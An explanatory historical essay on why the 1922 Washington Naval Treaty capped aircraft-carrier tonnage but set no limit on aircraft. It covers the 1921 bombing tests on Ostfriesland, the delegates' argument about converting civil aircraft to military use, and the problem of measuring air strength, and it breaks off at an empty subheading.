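# Why interwar naval treaties limited aircraft carriers but not aircraft

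## Navies and aircraft before the Washington Conference

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, an arms-control agreement, on 6 February 1922. It required the three largest navies to scrap many of their battleships and limited each country's battleship tonnage. It also limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers, which were then new and barely tried. It did not limit aircraft, although they were changing faster than any other weapon at sea. The delegates discussed a limit on aircraft but decided against it, chiefly because civil aeroplanes were so easy to turn to military use. The limits on carriers lasted until the end of 1936, and during those years no treaty limited the development of the aircraft that flew from carriers, or out to sea from land. Rules on artificial intelligence now raise a similar question, since several of them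 are based on the number of computer chips or the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, while the software keeps improving.

### The race in capital ships

In 1921 naval officers still measured a fleet's strength by its capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers carried guns as big as a battleship's but had less armour so that they could go faster. The First World War had removed the German fleet, and the American, British and Japanese navies were now building, or planning to build, with one another's fleets in mind.

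The American programme of 1916 consisted of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By November 1921 the navy had completed one of them. Some of the other fifteen were more than 80 per cent built, and the government had already spent over $330 million on them, as President Warren Harding and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, told the delegates on the opening day (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). The fifteen would have totalled 618,000 tons when finished. Japan had seven capital ships under construction or with material gathered for them, about 289,000 tons in all, and eight more planned.

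Britain was preparing to build four new capital ships. The American proposal called them "new Hoods", after the largest warship then afloat, and put them at 43,000 tons each. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, who sat in on the British delegation's private meetings, wrote in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* of ships approaching 50,000 tons, at about £10 million each. He objected less to the price of any one ship than to the fact that a new battleship began to go out of date almost as soon as it was finished, because a rival would be building a bigger one.

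Politicians were slow to stop naval expansion. In February 1921 American legislators voted to fund the continuation of the 1916 programme, which would have made their navy larger than Britain's. That same month Ozaki, a former Japanese minister, asked the Diet to support a naval agreement with Britain and the United States, and lost by 225 votes to 38. *Limitation of Armaments*, a newspaper's digest of cables, reported both votes and also that Senator William Borah of Idaho had moved an amendment calling for a disarmament conference.

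Support for Borah's side grew over the spring. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says all three governments faced pressure at home to spend less on ships. It adds that Japan also had a strategic motive, because Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, saw that a treaty limiting Japan's fleet would also shrink the American one. On 8 July 1921 the State Department informally asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference, according to the American delegates' report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

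### Who met in Washington, and why

The conference met from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. Nine powers attended; Germany and Soviet Russia were absent. Only five of the nine negotiated about ships, and Hughes explained that these five controlled most of the world's armament. The other four, Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal, took part because they had territory or interests in the Far East, and the American government wanted to settle quarrels there at the same time so that the naval powers would have less reason to arm.

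Hughes then surprised the delegates by reading out a list of ships to destroy. The Spectator (1921) reported a week later that the plan would scrap 66 capital ships, allow no new ones for ten years, and leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. Hughes argued that nobody could regulate a building competition while it went on, since each country built in response to the others, and that the only remedy was to end it. The final treaty changed the details of his plan but kept the main idea.

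Salmond told his prime minister that the treaty's "primary purpose and significance is financial". He noted that it did not forbid war and left each country free to build whatever it liked once war broke out. A treaty meant to save money would naturally begin with the most expensive ships. Aircraft were cheap by comparison, and finance ministers did not fear a race to build them.

### Tons as the measure of a navy

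To divide up naval strength, the delegates measured it in tons of displacement. A ship's displacement is the weight of water its hull pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Hughes told the conference that his naval experts considered the tonnage of capital ships a fair measure of a whole navy, because smaller vessels should be in some reasonable proportion to capital ships.

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official British print, defines a capital ship, for ships built after the treaty, as a warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. A ton is 2,240 pounds. Standard displacement is the weight of the complete ship with crew, ammunition, food and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

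The measure left out fuel as a compromise. A navy that expected to fight across the Pacific had to carry far more oil than one that stayed in the Mediterranean, and counting the oil would have used up more of its tonnage limit. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that no ship was ever in the condition described, though the compromise proved useful. The measure applied only to new ships. Completed ships kept the figures their own navies had given them, so the totals for existing fleets are not strictly comparable.

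The delegates set each country's share roughly according to the fleet it already had. This gave Britain and the United States equal battle fleets and Japan one three-fifths that size. Salmond notes that they could instead have considered each country's need for a navy or its ability to pay for one.

### Aircraft carriers in 1921

When the conference opened, HMS *Argus* was the only finished ship in the world with a clear deck from end to end on which aircraft could both take off and land. The British had converted it from an unfinished Italian liner and completed it in September 1918. It displaced about 14,500 tons, steamed at about 20 knots and carried fifteen to twenty aircraft.

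Britain had three more carriers under construction or conversion. HMS *Furious* began as a battlecruiser and spent the last year of the war with one deck forward for taking off and another aft for landing. The funnel and bridge between them created so much turbulence that landing was nearly impossible, and in 1921 the ship went in for rebuilding with a full deck. HMS *Eagle*, built on the hull of a battleship ordered by Chile, held flying trials in 1920 and then returned to the dockyard. HMS *Hermes*, which the navy had ordered as a carrier from the start, was launched in 1919 but did not enter service until 1924.

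The American carrier, USS *Langley*, was being converted from a coal ship. It joined the fleet in March 1922, after the treaty was signed, and could make about 15 knots, too slow to keep up with battleships. Japan launched *Hōshō* on 13 November 1921, the day after Hughes's speech. At about 7,500 tons, it was too small to count as a carrier under the treaty's definition, which covered only ships above 10,000 tons. France and Italy had no carrier in service. The treaty classed all carriers built or under construction in November 1921 as experimental and let their owners replace them at any age.

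The usefulness of these ships in battle depended on how much their aircraft could lift. The best striking aircraft that had flown from *Argus* was the Sopwith Cuckoo, a single-seat biplane with a speed of roughly 100 miles an hour. It carried one 18-inch torpedo of about 1,000 pounds, smaller than the 21-inch torpedoes that destroyers fired. Its total range was somewhat over 300 miles, so a target had to be well within 150 miles for the pilot to return. Land-based bombers could carry more. The US Army's Martin MB-2 lifted a 2,000-pound bomb, and bombers of this type had sunk the former German battleship *Ostfriesland* at anchor in July 1921, but the Martin's wings were wider than *Argus*'s deck. Most naval officers in 1921 saw the carrier as a ship that scouted for the battleships and helped them aim.

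### Who owned the aircraft

Britain merged its army and navy flying services into an independent Royal Air Force in April 1918. The air force owned the aircraft on the navy's carriers. This arrangement had opponents, and the RAF was looking for work that would justify its independence. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1921* records that a conference in Cairo in March 1921 approved a plan for the Air Ministry to take over the defence of Mesopotamia, partly to show that a separate air arm was worth having.

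The United States had separate army and navy air services. The chief of the Army Air Service and the navy's director of naval aviation were both members of the government's aviation research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (1921). An official mission that had studied aviation in Europe wanted to put all American flying, civil and military, under one department with a seat in the cabinet. The secretary of war, Newton Baker, rejected this as going too far, according to the newspaper report *Concentration Air Activities*. The House Committee on Naval Affairs still considered a united air service, along with the navy's need for carriers, in the hearings published in *Naval Policy of the U.S., Including Discussions on Limitation of Armaments* (1921). In Japan the army and the navy each ran their own aircraft. Italy's army and navy did the same until the government decided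 to merge their air services, as the British air minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1923).

A limit on "naval aircraft" would therefore have meant something different in each country. In Britain, strictly speaking, the navy had none.

Figures for military aircraft are rough. The Salisbury Evening Post's *France Leads Air Supremacy Race* (1922) reported figures from Brigadier General William Mitchell of the US Army Air Service: 2,000 aircraft in service in France, 600 in Britain with another 3,000 in reserve, and 360 in the United States. Mitchell was campaigning for a bigger American air force, so he had reason to make the others look strong. His American figure, at least, is of the right order of magnitude, since the British Air Ministry estimated in 1923 that the United States had about 500 aircraft, excluding trainers.

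### Civil aircraft

The case against limiting aircraft rested on civil aircraft, so their number matters. Each country counted them differently, and the figures nearest in date are mostly from 1922.

Captain Frederick Guest, the air minister, said in May 1922 that Britain had 115 aircraft with certificates of airworthiness, including those giving seaside joyrides (Hansard, 1922). Only 18 worked the routes from London to Paris and Brussels. He put the German total at 225, of which 100 were old military machines in bad condition. French airlines had grown from 46 aeroplanes to 258 in three years, according to Aviation Week (1922). The United States had the most, about 1,200. Time's *Aeronautics*, which took that number from the industry's annual report, reports that established companies ran half of them. Young "gypsy" pilots also bought obsolete government aeroplanes for a few hundred dollars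 and flew passengers wherever they could find them.

Official registers give much bigger totals. Hansard (1923) records that in March 1923 the British register held 817 aircraft and the French 1,030. But manufacturers had built only 200 of the 817 since the beginning of 1919. The rest were almost certainly left over from the war, and since only 115 had been fit to fly a year earlier, the total suggests that a great many never flew.

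Commercial aviation was also struggling. British aircraft flew 642,000 miles on commercial routes in 1920 but only 224,000 in 1921, according to Guest's February figures in Hansard (1922). American factories built 437 aircraft in 1921, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1956* (1956) classes only 48 as civil. Some of the better American passenger services used navy-type flying boats.

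Britain's civil air fleet was tiny compared with its military one, while the American civil fleet was, by Mitchell's count, about three times the size of the air force in service. In both countries, much of the civil fleet was former military equipment. Conversion was easy in 1921, and nearly all of it was from military to civil use, but the delegates in Washington were worried about civil aircraft being converted to military use.

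### What the treaty capped and what it left free

| Kind of limit | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Total tonnage for each country, with limits on ship size and guns as well | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers: 135,000 tons each for the first two, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy |
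| Ship size (10,000 tons) and gun calibre (8 inches) only | Cruisers, in any number |
| None in practice | Destroyers, submarines, and aircraft of every kind, whether at sea or on land |

The limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns also applied to destroyers and submarines, but had no practical effect because these ships were much smaller. Merchant ships were also unlimited in number, though Article XIV forbade governments to prepare them in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks to take 6-inch guns. The National WWII Museum lists carriers among the ships that the reductions did not affect. No country had to scrap a carrier, but Article VII still capped carrier tonnage.

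The gaps in the table have different causes. Hughes also asked for limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but did not get them. The British wanted to abolish the submarine, and when the other delegations refused, Britain would not accept a limit on the ships that hunted submarines. The American plan of 12 November set a figure for almost every kind of fighting ship but stated that it proposed none for naval aircraft, so there was no aircraft limit for other delegations to defeat.

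The treaty's drafters clearly expected aircraft to become more dangerous. They banned the rebuilding of old capital ships, with few exceptions, but allowed each ship up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack. They also provided for a new conference after eight years because of possible "technical and scientific developments". Within months, Salmond, who had signed for New Zealand, wrote with regret that the treaty restricted battleships but left "unrestricted the growth of the most formidable enemy" they might have to face.

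## The bombing tests of 1921

In June and July 1921, American airmen bombed four former German warships and an old American battleship off the Virginia Capes, the headlands at the mouth of Chesapeake Bay. The German battleship *Ostfriesland* was the last to sink, on 21 July, less than four months before the Washington Conference opened. Supporters and critics of battleships both cited the results.

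The Navy had already run a smaller trial in late 1920, when it exploded charges on and around the old battleship *Indiana*. Its aircraft dropped only dummy bombs on the ship. According to *Aviation in the U.S. Army, 1919-1939*, an official Air Force history, the trial attracted little notice until a London paper printed a photograph of the wreck. General "Billy" Mitchell, by then the Air Service's assistant chief, used the resulting row to press for a test with real bombs. The Navy soon had suitable targets, because the United States had received eleven warships from the surrendered German fleet and had to destroy or disarm them by 9 August 1921. In February the Navy invited the Army to help bomb them.

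### The rules

The minutes of planning meetings in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921) show that the two services wanted different things from the tests. Captain Kurtz, for the Navy, said on 10 May that the main object was to learn what the explosives did, rather than to try out tactics. The airmen would therefore start with small bombs and work up to large ones, stopping between attacks on the cruiser and the battleship so that a board of observers could go aboard. Another naval officer, Captain Watts, pointed out that a 2,000-pound bomb would sink a destroyer immediately, so they would learn nothing about how much damage it could stand. Mitchell answered that once his men got going, "we want to follow up our attacks and push it."

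He also asked whether a bomb that burst in the water beside the ship would count as a hit and lead to an inspection. Kurtz thought the observers should examine the ship in that case but left the decision to them, and the lack of a firm rule mattered a great deal in July.

Mitchell got some of what he wanted. The Navy gave him a fairly free hand with the destroyer and agreed that the Army could try for two direct hits on the battleship with its heaviest bomb. It refused to let anyone use torpedoes or to move the targets to a spot off Cape Hatteras, where deep water lay 30 miles from land. Instead, it anchored them about 70 miles from his airfield. Destroyers waited every seven miles along the route to guide the pilots and rescue any who came down in the sea. When Kurtz asked on 18 May whether he was content with the arrangements, Mitchell replied, "Everything is satisfactory to us."

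### What the airmen dropped and what they hit

Captain Alfred Johnson commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft and directed the bombing from his flagship, *Shawmut*. He published the following counts in *The Naval Bombing Experiments* in October 1921.

| Target and date | Aircraft and bombs | Dropped | Direct hits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine *U-117*, 21 June | 3 Navy flying boats, 163 lb | 12 | 2 | Sank in 12 minutes |
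| Battleship *Iowa*, 29 June | 13 Navy seaplanes, dummy bombs | 80 | 2 | No live bombs used |
| Destroyer *G-102*, 13 July | 11 Army fighters, 25 lb | 44 | 21 | Still afloat |
| | 11 Army Martin bombers, 300 lb | 44 | 3 | Sank |
| Cruiser *Frankfurt*, 18 July | Navy, 250 lb | 24 | 5 | Still afloat |
| | Army, 500 lb | 29 | 2 | Still afloat |
| | Navy, 520 lb | 7 | 3 | Still afloat |
| | Army Martin bombers, 600 lb | 14 | 2 | Sank |
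| Battleship *Ostfriesland*, 20 July | Navy, 250 lb | 33 | 8 | Slight damage above water |
| | Navy, 550 lb | 8 | 4 | |
| | Army, 600 lb | 11 | 1 | Leaking by next morning |
| *Ostfriesland*, 21 July | Army, 1,100 lb | 5 | 3 | Settling further |
| | Army, 2,000 lb | 7 | 0 | Sank |

Other official counts differ somewhat. *Aviation in the U.S. Army* says that sixteen Martins attacked the destroyer and scored seven hits. It credits the fighters with 25 hits but adds that four were duds, which probably explains Johnson's figure of 21. His figures for *Frankfurt* add up to 74 bombs, the same total as in the naval aviation chronology reproduced by HistoryCentral. His figures for *Ostfriesland* add up to 64, compared with 63 in the chronology and 69 in a later Navy report. The chronology gives no total for hits, but the later report also gives sixteen, as Johnson does.

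*Iowa* was the only target that moved. Another battleship steered it by radio, and the airmen first had to find it in 25,000 square miles of sea, which took just under two hours. They then dropped 80 bombs from 4,000 feet, twice the height used in the other tests, and 78 missed. Naval Gazing (2019) notes that the ship was making only 6 knots and that most of the misses fell around the bow, apparently because the pilots overestimated its speed.

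A bomb takes about 16 seconds to fall 4,000 feet, ignoring air resistance. In that time a ship at 6 knots moves about 160 feet, and one at 21 knots about 560 feet, so a modern battleship would have been much harder to hit. But Johnson calculated that fifteen of the bombs would have struck a ship with *Ostfriesland*'s larger deck, and critics who counted only direct hits had not yet seen how much damage a near miss could do.

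### Why the near misses did the damage

*Ostfriesland* was a tough ship. It struck a mine on its way home from the Battle of Jutland in 1916 and was back in service two months later, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2021). Its hull had four layers of steel and many watertight compartments. Thirteen direct hits on the first day did little harm. But by the next morning the stern had sunk three feet, the ship leaned 5 degrees to port, and water had entered the engine and boiler rooms through damage from bombs that had missed.

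Johnson explained this by noting that an explosion takes the path of least resistance. When a bomb goes off on an open deck or at the surface of the sea, much of its force escapes into the air. A bomb with a delayed fuse sinks before it explodes, so the surrounding water confines the blast. Because water hardly compresses, it carries the shock to the hull, and the expanding gas pushes more water against the side. Battleships had their thickest armour where enemy shells were likely to hit, and much thinner plating lower down. If this plating buckled or its seams opened, the compartments behind it flooded, as they did when a ship hit a mine.

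Direct hits had to get through the armoured deck to reach anything vital. On *Ostfriesland* that deck was between two and three inches thick, and none of the bombs penetrated it because they were falling too slowly. Johnson estimated that a 1,000-pound bomb released at 4,000 feet would be travelling at about 500 feet per second when it struck. Its maximum speed was about 1,100 feet per second, but it would have to fall from 30,000 feet or more to reach that. Most of the bombers were at 2,000 feet or below.

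Before the tests, the two commanders, Johnson and Mitchell, agreed aboard *Shawmut* that near misses would probably do the German ships more harm than hits. Johnson had told Mitchell about an accident at Guantánamo, which he describes in his 1959 memoir, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*. A 100-pound practice bomb fell near a minesweeper, and the shock travelled through the ship's water pipes and damaged its condenser.

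### How Mitchell sank the *Ostfriesland*

On the morning of 21 July an Army pilot hit *Ostfriesland* with the first 1,100-pound bomb. The rules called for a pause, and *Shawmut* signalled the airmen to stop, but they dropped four more. Mitchell's brigade said afterwards that the attack had been too fast for the signal. According to Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, the Army crews ignored the signal and replied that they would let *Shawmut* know when the observers could safely board.

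The Army had permission to drop three 2,000-pound bombs, with an inspection after the first hit. Mitchell sent eleven bombers. He sent word to *Shawmut* that they would continue until they had two hits, but he had ordered the crews to aim for the water beside the ship. Without a hit, they did not have to stop for an inspection. According to *Aviation in the U.S. Army*, the second bomb struck the side armour and glanced off before exploding, but Johnson recorded no hits. The most destructive bomb burst under the port side near the stern. As the ship leaned over, water poured in through broken portholes and gun openings. It capsized and sank 22 minutes after the first of the big bombs fell.

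The attack proved that bombs could sink a battleship, but it spoiled the experiment. No one inspected the hull between the 2,000-pound bombs, so no one could tell how much damage each had done, or whether one or two would have been enough to sink a ship that was already flooding. No one learned what such a bomb would do if it hit the deck, either. Johnson wrote a formal report on the Army's disregard of orders, but years later he was more forgiving and remarked that Mitchell would have looked ridiculous if the ship had stayed afloat.

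The board of observers listed the tests' other weaknesses. Apart from *Iowa*, the ships lay at anchor. None had a crew to pump out water and repair leaks, or guns and fighters to drive off the bombers. The weather was good whenever the airmen flew, and they flew low. The board still concluded that the aeroplane was "a powerful weapon of offense", because bombs alone had sunk every ship the airmen had tried to sink.

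A few of the conditions helped the ships. There were no men on deck to kill, and Johnson thought the vessels would probably have been out of action well before they sank. The tests also banned torpedoes, which aircraft already carried. Torpedoes did most of the damage when Japanese aircraft sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* in 1941.

### Mitchell and the Joint Board

The Joint Army and Navy Board, which brought together the heads of the two services, issued its report on 19 August, signed by General John Pershing, the army chief of staff. The *Report of Joint Board on results of aviation and ordnance tests*, which the Navy reprinted in 1926, called the battleship "still the backbone of the fleet" and said that aircraft had added to the dangers it faced but had not made it obsolete. The board accepted that the bombs had beaten these ships' built-in defences. It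 also warned that darkness, fog and bad weather would make a fleet much harder for aircraft to find, according to a newspaper report quoted in JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021).

The board nevertheless called for aircraft carriers, better anti-aircraft guns and "the maximum possible development of aviation in both the Army and Navy". The secretary of war and the acting secretary of the navy had the report published.

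Mitchell sent his own report to the chief of the Air Service, General Charles Menoher, on 29 August. He wrote that bombs could easily destroy "seacraft of all kinds, up to and including the most modern of battleships", and argued that the country could defend itself against any invasion if it had enough bombers. He wanted a department of national defence with an air force responsible for the coast and for the sea up to 200 miles out. Menoher disapproved of the report, but it leaked to the newspapers on 13 September.

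The bombs sank the ships, but Mitchell and the Joint Board disagreed about whether a modern battleship would also have sunk if it had been under way and shooting back, with fighters overhead. The tests could not settle this, and neither side was impartial. Mitchell was campaigning for an independent air force, while the members of the Joint Board ran the services he wanted to take the aircraft from.

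Mitchell and Johnson differed less in practice than the talk of obsolete battleships suggests. Mitchell's plan left the high seas to the Navy, and Johnson accepted that land-based bombers could sink ships 100 to 200 miles offshore. Johnson saw little danger farther out because no carrier could yet operate aircraft heavy enough to lift the big bombs. He qualified this with "at this time", and the whole argument that battleships were safe in mid-ocean depended on how long that limit would last. The Joint Board's case also depended on it, at least partly.

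### The *Alabama* and the *Washington*

Mitchell got another target in September 1921, the old battleship *Alabama*. The Air Service had asked for a ship in working order to learn what would put it out of action, but neither service could find the $450,000 this would have cost. The airmen began with tear gas and phosphorus bombs. Six of eight 100-pound phosphorus bombs hit, and burning fumes covered the ship. The airmen also tried a night attack by the light of flares, but the flares dazzled them and spoiled their aim. They had no torpedoes, so they could only rehearse a torpedo attack. On 26 September seven Martin bombers dropped 1,100- and 2,000-pound bombs and sank the ship.

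Several of these heavy bombs made holes in *Alabama* or tore away its funnels, so the test provided some evidence about direct hits that the July attacks had not. Mitchell concluded that no battleship in service or planned for the near future could withstand heavy bombs. But *Alabama* was older than *Ostfriesland* and also lay at anchor with nobody aboard, so the trial could not support a claim about new ships. In 1923 his bombers sank two more old battleships, *Virginia* and *New Jersey*, in similar conditions, though this time they dropped some bombs from 6,000 and 10,000 feet.

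In the autumn of 1924, the Navy tested the new hull of *Washington*, an unfinished battleship that the treaty obliged the United States to scrap. Extra compartments along its sides were designed to absorb underwater explosions before they reached the inner hull. The Navy set off charges in the water equal to three of the largest bombs and two of the largest torpedoes. The inner hull held. The ship never leaned more than 5 degrees, and lighted candles on the deck stayed upright. With no pumps running, it floated for four days, through a gale, until a battleship sank it with fourteen shells. Time's *Direct Hits* summarised these details from a report by the Navy's General Board to the president.

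After *Ostfriesland* sank, a cable printed in Shannon News' *Air and Sea Power* (1921) reported that experts thought it practically impossible to build a hull that could survive such explosions. The *Washington* test is strong evidence against that view, and it supports the Joint Board's caution about drawing conclusions from older ships. The test has limits, though, because the Navy chose the number and position of the charges, and *Ostfriesland* had faced more than three heavy bombs. The General Board was also defending the battleship's share of the budget while a House committee investigated military aviation.

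Its confidence in anti-aircraft guns was less well founded. It reported that gunners had hit a cloth target towed at 4,500 feet in three trials out of four. Johnson, who did not support Mitchell's cause, wrote in his memoir that later tests before the Second World War showed that such guns could seldom bring down high-flying aircraft. An airman dropped an armour-piercing shell on *Washington* from 4,000 feet. The shell hit the deck but failed to pierce it, and the General Board admitted that one dropped from higher might have done so.

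### Did the tests influence the delegates?

The sinking of *Ostfriesland* cannot be the reason for the conference, because the State Department sounded out the other powers on 8 July, when aircraft had sunk only a submarine in the tests. Politicians had been comparing battleships with aircraft for months by then. In February the House Committee on Naval Affairs took evidence on arms limitation and on the bombing of *Indiana* at the same hearings. The secretary of the navy also sent the Senate a report on whether to suspend capital-ship building, and Aviation Week (1921) printed passages from it about aircraft.

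The governments that came to Washington knew about the tests. Foreign observers watched them from the transport *Henderson*, according to the Wisconsin Veterans Museum's *The Admirals Wept*. News agencies cabled the results and the Joint Board's verdict abroad. In August, Aviation Week (1921) reported that senators were citing the bombing as a reason to build carriers and strengthen air defences. The British Admiralty had the Joint Board's report by May 1922, when a minister offered typed copies to members of Parliament (Hansard, 1922). But that was three months after the treaty, and he did not say when the Admiralty had received it.

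The delegates' knowledge of the tests does not show that the tests influenced the treaty. The treaty is broadly consistent with the Joint Board's reading, since it kept capital ships as the measure of a navy and allowed for carriers. But Hughes's naval advisers did not need the bombing to persuade them that battleships mattered most. The allowance of 3,000 tons for extra protection looks more like a response to *Ostfriesland*, although it also covered submarine attack, a danger navies had known about since the war. No statement by a delegate that the tests had changed his mind was found in the official histories and contemporary reports used here.

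Later writers have mostly discussed the tests' effect on the American services. *Aviation in the U.S. Army* credits the tests with encouraging naval aviation and anti-aircraft defence, while *Airpower in 20th Century* holds that Mitchell's attacks on his superiors did American aviation more harm than good. Neither judgement is evidence about the treaty negotiations. The treaty did not end the controversy, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Employment and Tactics of Aircraft in Naval Warfare* described in 1922 as still raging throughout the world.

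Mitchell himself is the closest documented link. In November and December 1921 he served on the staff of the American delegation and on the subcommittee on aircraft, until the Air Service sent him to Europe to study aviation. *Aviation in the U.S. Army* mentions the appointment but does not record what he argued.

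## Why the delegates left aircraft out, November 1921 to February 1922

The American plan of 12 November 1921 divided all fighting craft other than capital ships into three classes, one of which was "airplane carriers and aircraft". Harding and Hughes offered tonnage limits for every kind of ship in these classes, but dealt with aircraft in one sentence of paragraph 27: "The limitation of naval aircraft is not proposed."

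| Craft in the American plan | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers, flotilla leaders and destroyers | 450,000 tons | 450,000 tons | 270,000 tons |
| Submarines | 90,000 tons | 90,000 tons | 54,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 tons | 80,000 tons | 48,000 tons |
| Naval aircraft | No limit | No limit | No limit |

All the tonnages follow the same 5:5:3 ratio as the battle fleets. The delegates kept a total only for carriers, which they raised.

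In a note under paragraph 27 of their proposal, the Americans explained that they did not think a limit on naval aircraft practicable because manufacturers could readily adapt such aircraft "from special types of commercial aircraft". By writing "special", they conceded that only some civil aircraft would make useful naval ones.

The Americans faced a similar problem with merchant ships. Britain had armed dozens of liners as auxiliary cruisers during the war, and the American plan ends by calling for rules on converting merchant ships, which would matter more as navies shrank. In Article XIV, the delegates restricted peacetime preparations for such conversions.

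The delegates could have written a similar rule for aircraft, perhaps by forbidding governments to fit airliners with bomb racks, but it would probably have achieved less. A liner with a few 6-inch guns had no armour and could not fight a battleship, so converted liners hardly threatened the limits on capital ships. But in 1921 a bomber and an airliner could be almost the same machine. The British firm Handley Page had turned its wartime bombers into airliners, and the French firm Farman had designed its Goliath as a bomber before selling it to airlines.

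### The aircraft committee

The conference asked aviation experts from the five naval powers to report on limiting aircraft in number, character and use. The American experts included Mitchell and Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics.

Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921), a cable sent from Washington on 29 December, reported that the experts could not recommend how many military aeroplanes each country should have, because nobody could limit the peacetime aeroplanes that a country could easily convert for war. They did think a treaty could limit the number of airships and other lighter-than-air craft. They also thought that five countries were too few to lay down rules for using aircraft in war, and wanted a wider conference to consider the matter.

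A larger conference could take up the rules of war, and a commission of jurists did so at The Hague a year later. But inviting more countries would not make civil aircraft harder to convert to military use.

The experts had figures for the air strength of all five powers. Aviation (1922), an American trade magazine now called Aviation Week, printed their report on 30 January and the tables they had compiled a week later. The tables gave authorised and actual strength and covered aircraft in immediate reserve as well as those in active service. The experts evidently thought they could count military aircraft well enough to compare them.

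The delegates turned to aircraft on Saturday 7 January 1922, just after agreeing to ban the use of poison gas. Experts had advised them in a report that limits on the number or military features of aircraft would be unwise and impracticable. On Monday several delegates spoke about the report, and the committee dropped the idea of a limit. The treaty they signed four weeks later did not limit airships either.

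Gas had presented much the same difficulty as aircraft. *Limiting War Weapons*, a newspaper report on the British position from early December, pointed out that countries could not stop making chemicals in peacetime just because they might use them in war. The five powers therefore banned the use of gas and left the chemical industry alone. They could not ban the use of aircraft in the same way, because they all relied on aircraft for scouting as well as bombing. They could have banned particular uses, such as bombing towns, but that would not have limited the number or quality of a country's aircraft.

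### How could a treaty measure air strength?

Even without the problem of civil aircraft, the delegates would have needed a unit for measuring air strength, as they had tons for ships. They could have counted aircraft, but then a single-seat fighter would have counted as much as a twin-engined bomber. A country at its limit would have had good reason to replace small aircraft with large ones.

A limit on total engine power would have encouraged the opposite, a large number of small machines. The newspaper cable *Question of Limitation* reports that in April 1927 a disarmament commission at Geneva looked favourably on a Swedish proposal to limit both numbers and horsepower, which would avoid encouraging either. The Washington delegates had done something similar with ships by limiting both total tonnage and individual size. So the choice between numbers and horsepower was not a sufficient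 reason to give up on limiting aircraft.

Another weakness of horsepower as a measure was that it covered only the engine. A better wing or a lighter frame would let the same engine carry a bomb farther, so a country could improve its air force without using more of its allowance.

Lifting capacity would have been a better measure of a bomber's usefulness. But crews divided the load between fuel and bombs according to the distance they had to fly, so the weight of bombs varied from one flight to the next. Lifting capacity was also a poor measure of a fighter's usefulness, which depended on its speed and how well it climbed and turned.

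Limiting pilots instead of machines would have been difficult because many civil pilots had learned to fly during the war and a government could call them up. Spending limits would have been hard to compare between countries because Britain paid for its military flying through the Air Ministry, while the American army and navy had separate budgets. Hall's *Professional Notes* reported to American naval officers that several French ministries shared the air budget for 1922, with only a small part going to the navy and some of the money subsidising airlines.

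The rules for ships also relied on the slow pace of shipbuilding. A shipyard took years to build a battleship and could hardly hide it. Under the American plan, a navy could replace a destroyer or submarine after 12 years, a cruiser after 17 and a carrier after 20. Each government would tell the others when it laid the keel of a new ship, finished it and scrapped the old one. It was not allowed to make parts in advance.

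Aircraft wore out in a few years, and factories could build them quickly. American manufacturers built about 14,000 in 1918, more than thirty times as many as in 1921. Even if every country had kept to a limit in peacetime, the treaty allowed a country at war to suspend its obligations, and the numbers could have changed completely within a year. This is a better argument against a limit than the difficulty of choosing a unit, but it doesn't apply to the first months of a war, when a country would have to fight with the aircraft and trained crews it already had.

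Airships were more like ships than aeroplanes were. The largest were over 600 feet long and needed enormous sheds, and no country had many of them. This probably explains why the experts thought a limit on airships was feasible.

### Testing the convertibility argument

The argument that the Americans and the aircraft committee relied on has three premises:

1. A country can quickly turn civil aircraft into military ones.
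2. Governments should not hold back civil aviation, so a treaty should not limit civil aircraft.
3. A limit on military aircraft alone would favour the country with the largest civil fleet.

If all three are true, a limit on military aircraft would not keep countries at their agreed strengths and might leave some worse off than with no limit.

The British wanted to abolish submarines but not bombing aeroplanes. They argued that commercial aeroplanes could fight in a war, whereas submarines had no commercial use, according to *Limiting War Weapons*. The distinction was convenient for Britain, which had suffered badly from submarines. Salmond reported that Britain had needed about 3,000 anti-submarine craft during the First World War to deal with an average of nine or ten German submarines near its coasts.

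Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy explained the third premise in his introduction to Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of attempts to restrict weapons. Fisher imagined all countries sinking their warships and combat aircraft in the Atlantic. The country with the most merchant ships could then arm them and command the sea. In the same way, the country with the largest commercial air fleet could command the air.

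That might have been true if countries had abolished their air forces. A limit would have left them with military aircraft, and the few civil ones in Europe would not have added much. If Britain had armed all 115 civil aircraft that were airworthy in May 1922, it would have added about a fifth to the 600 military aircraft that Mitchell said it had in service. If the 3,000 he said it had in reserve are included, the increase would have been about 3 per cent. The French airlines' 258 aeroplanes would have added about 13 per cent to France's 2,000 military aircraft.

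The United States, by contrast, had more than twice as many civil aircraft as military ones. On these figures, it would have gained the most from a limit on military aircraft alone, but it declined to propose one. Many of its civil aircraft were obsolete government machines, however, so the gain in fighting strength would have been much smaller than the numbers suggest.

#### Which civil aircraft could fight at sea?

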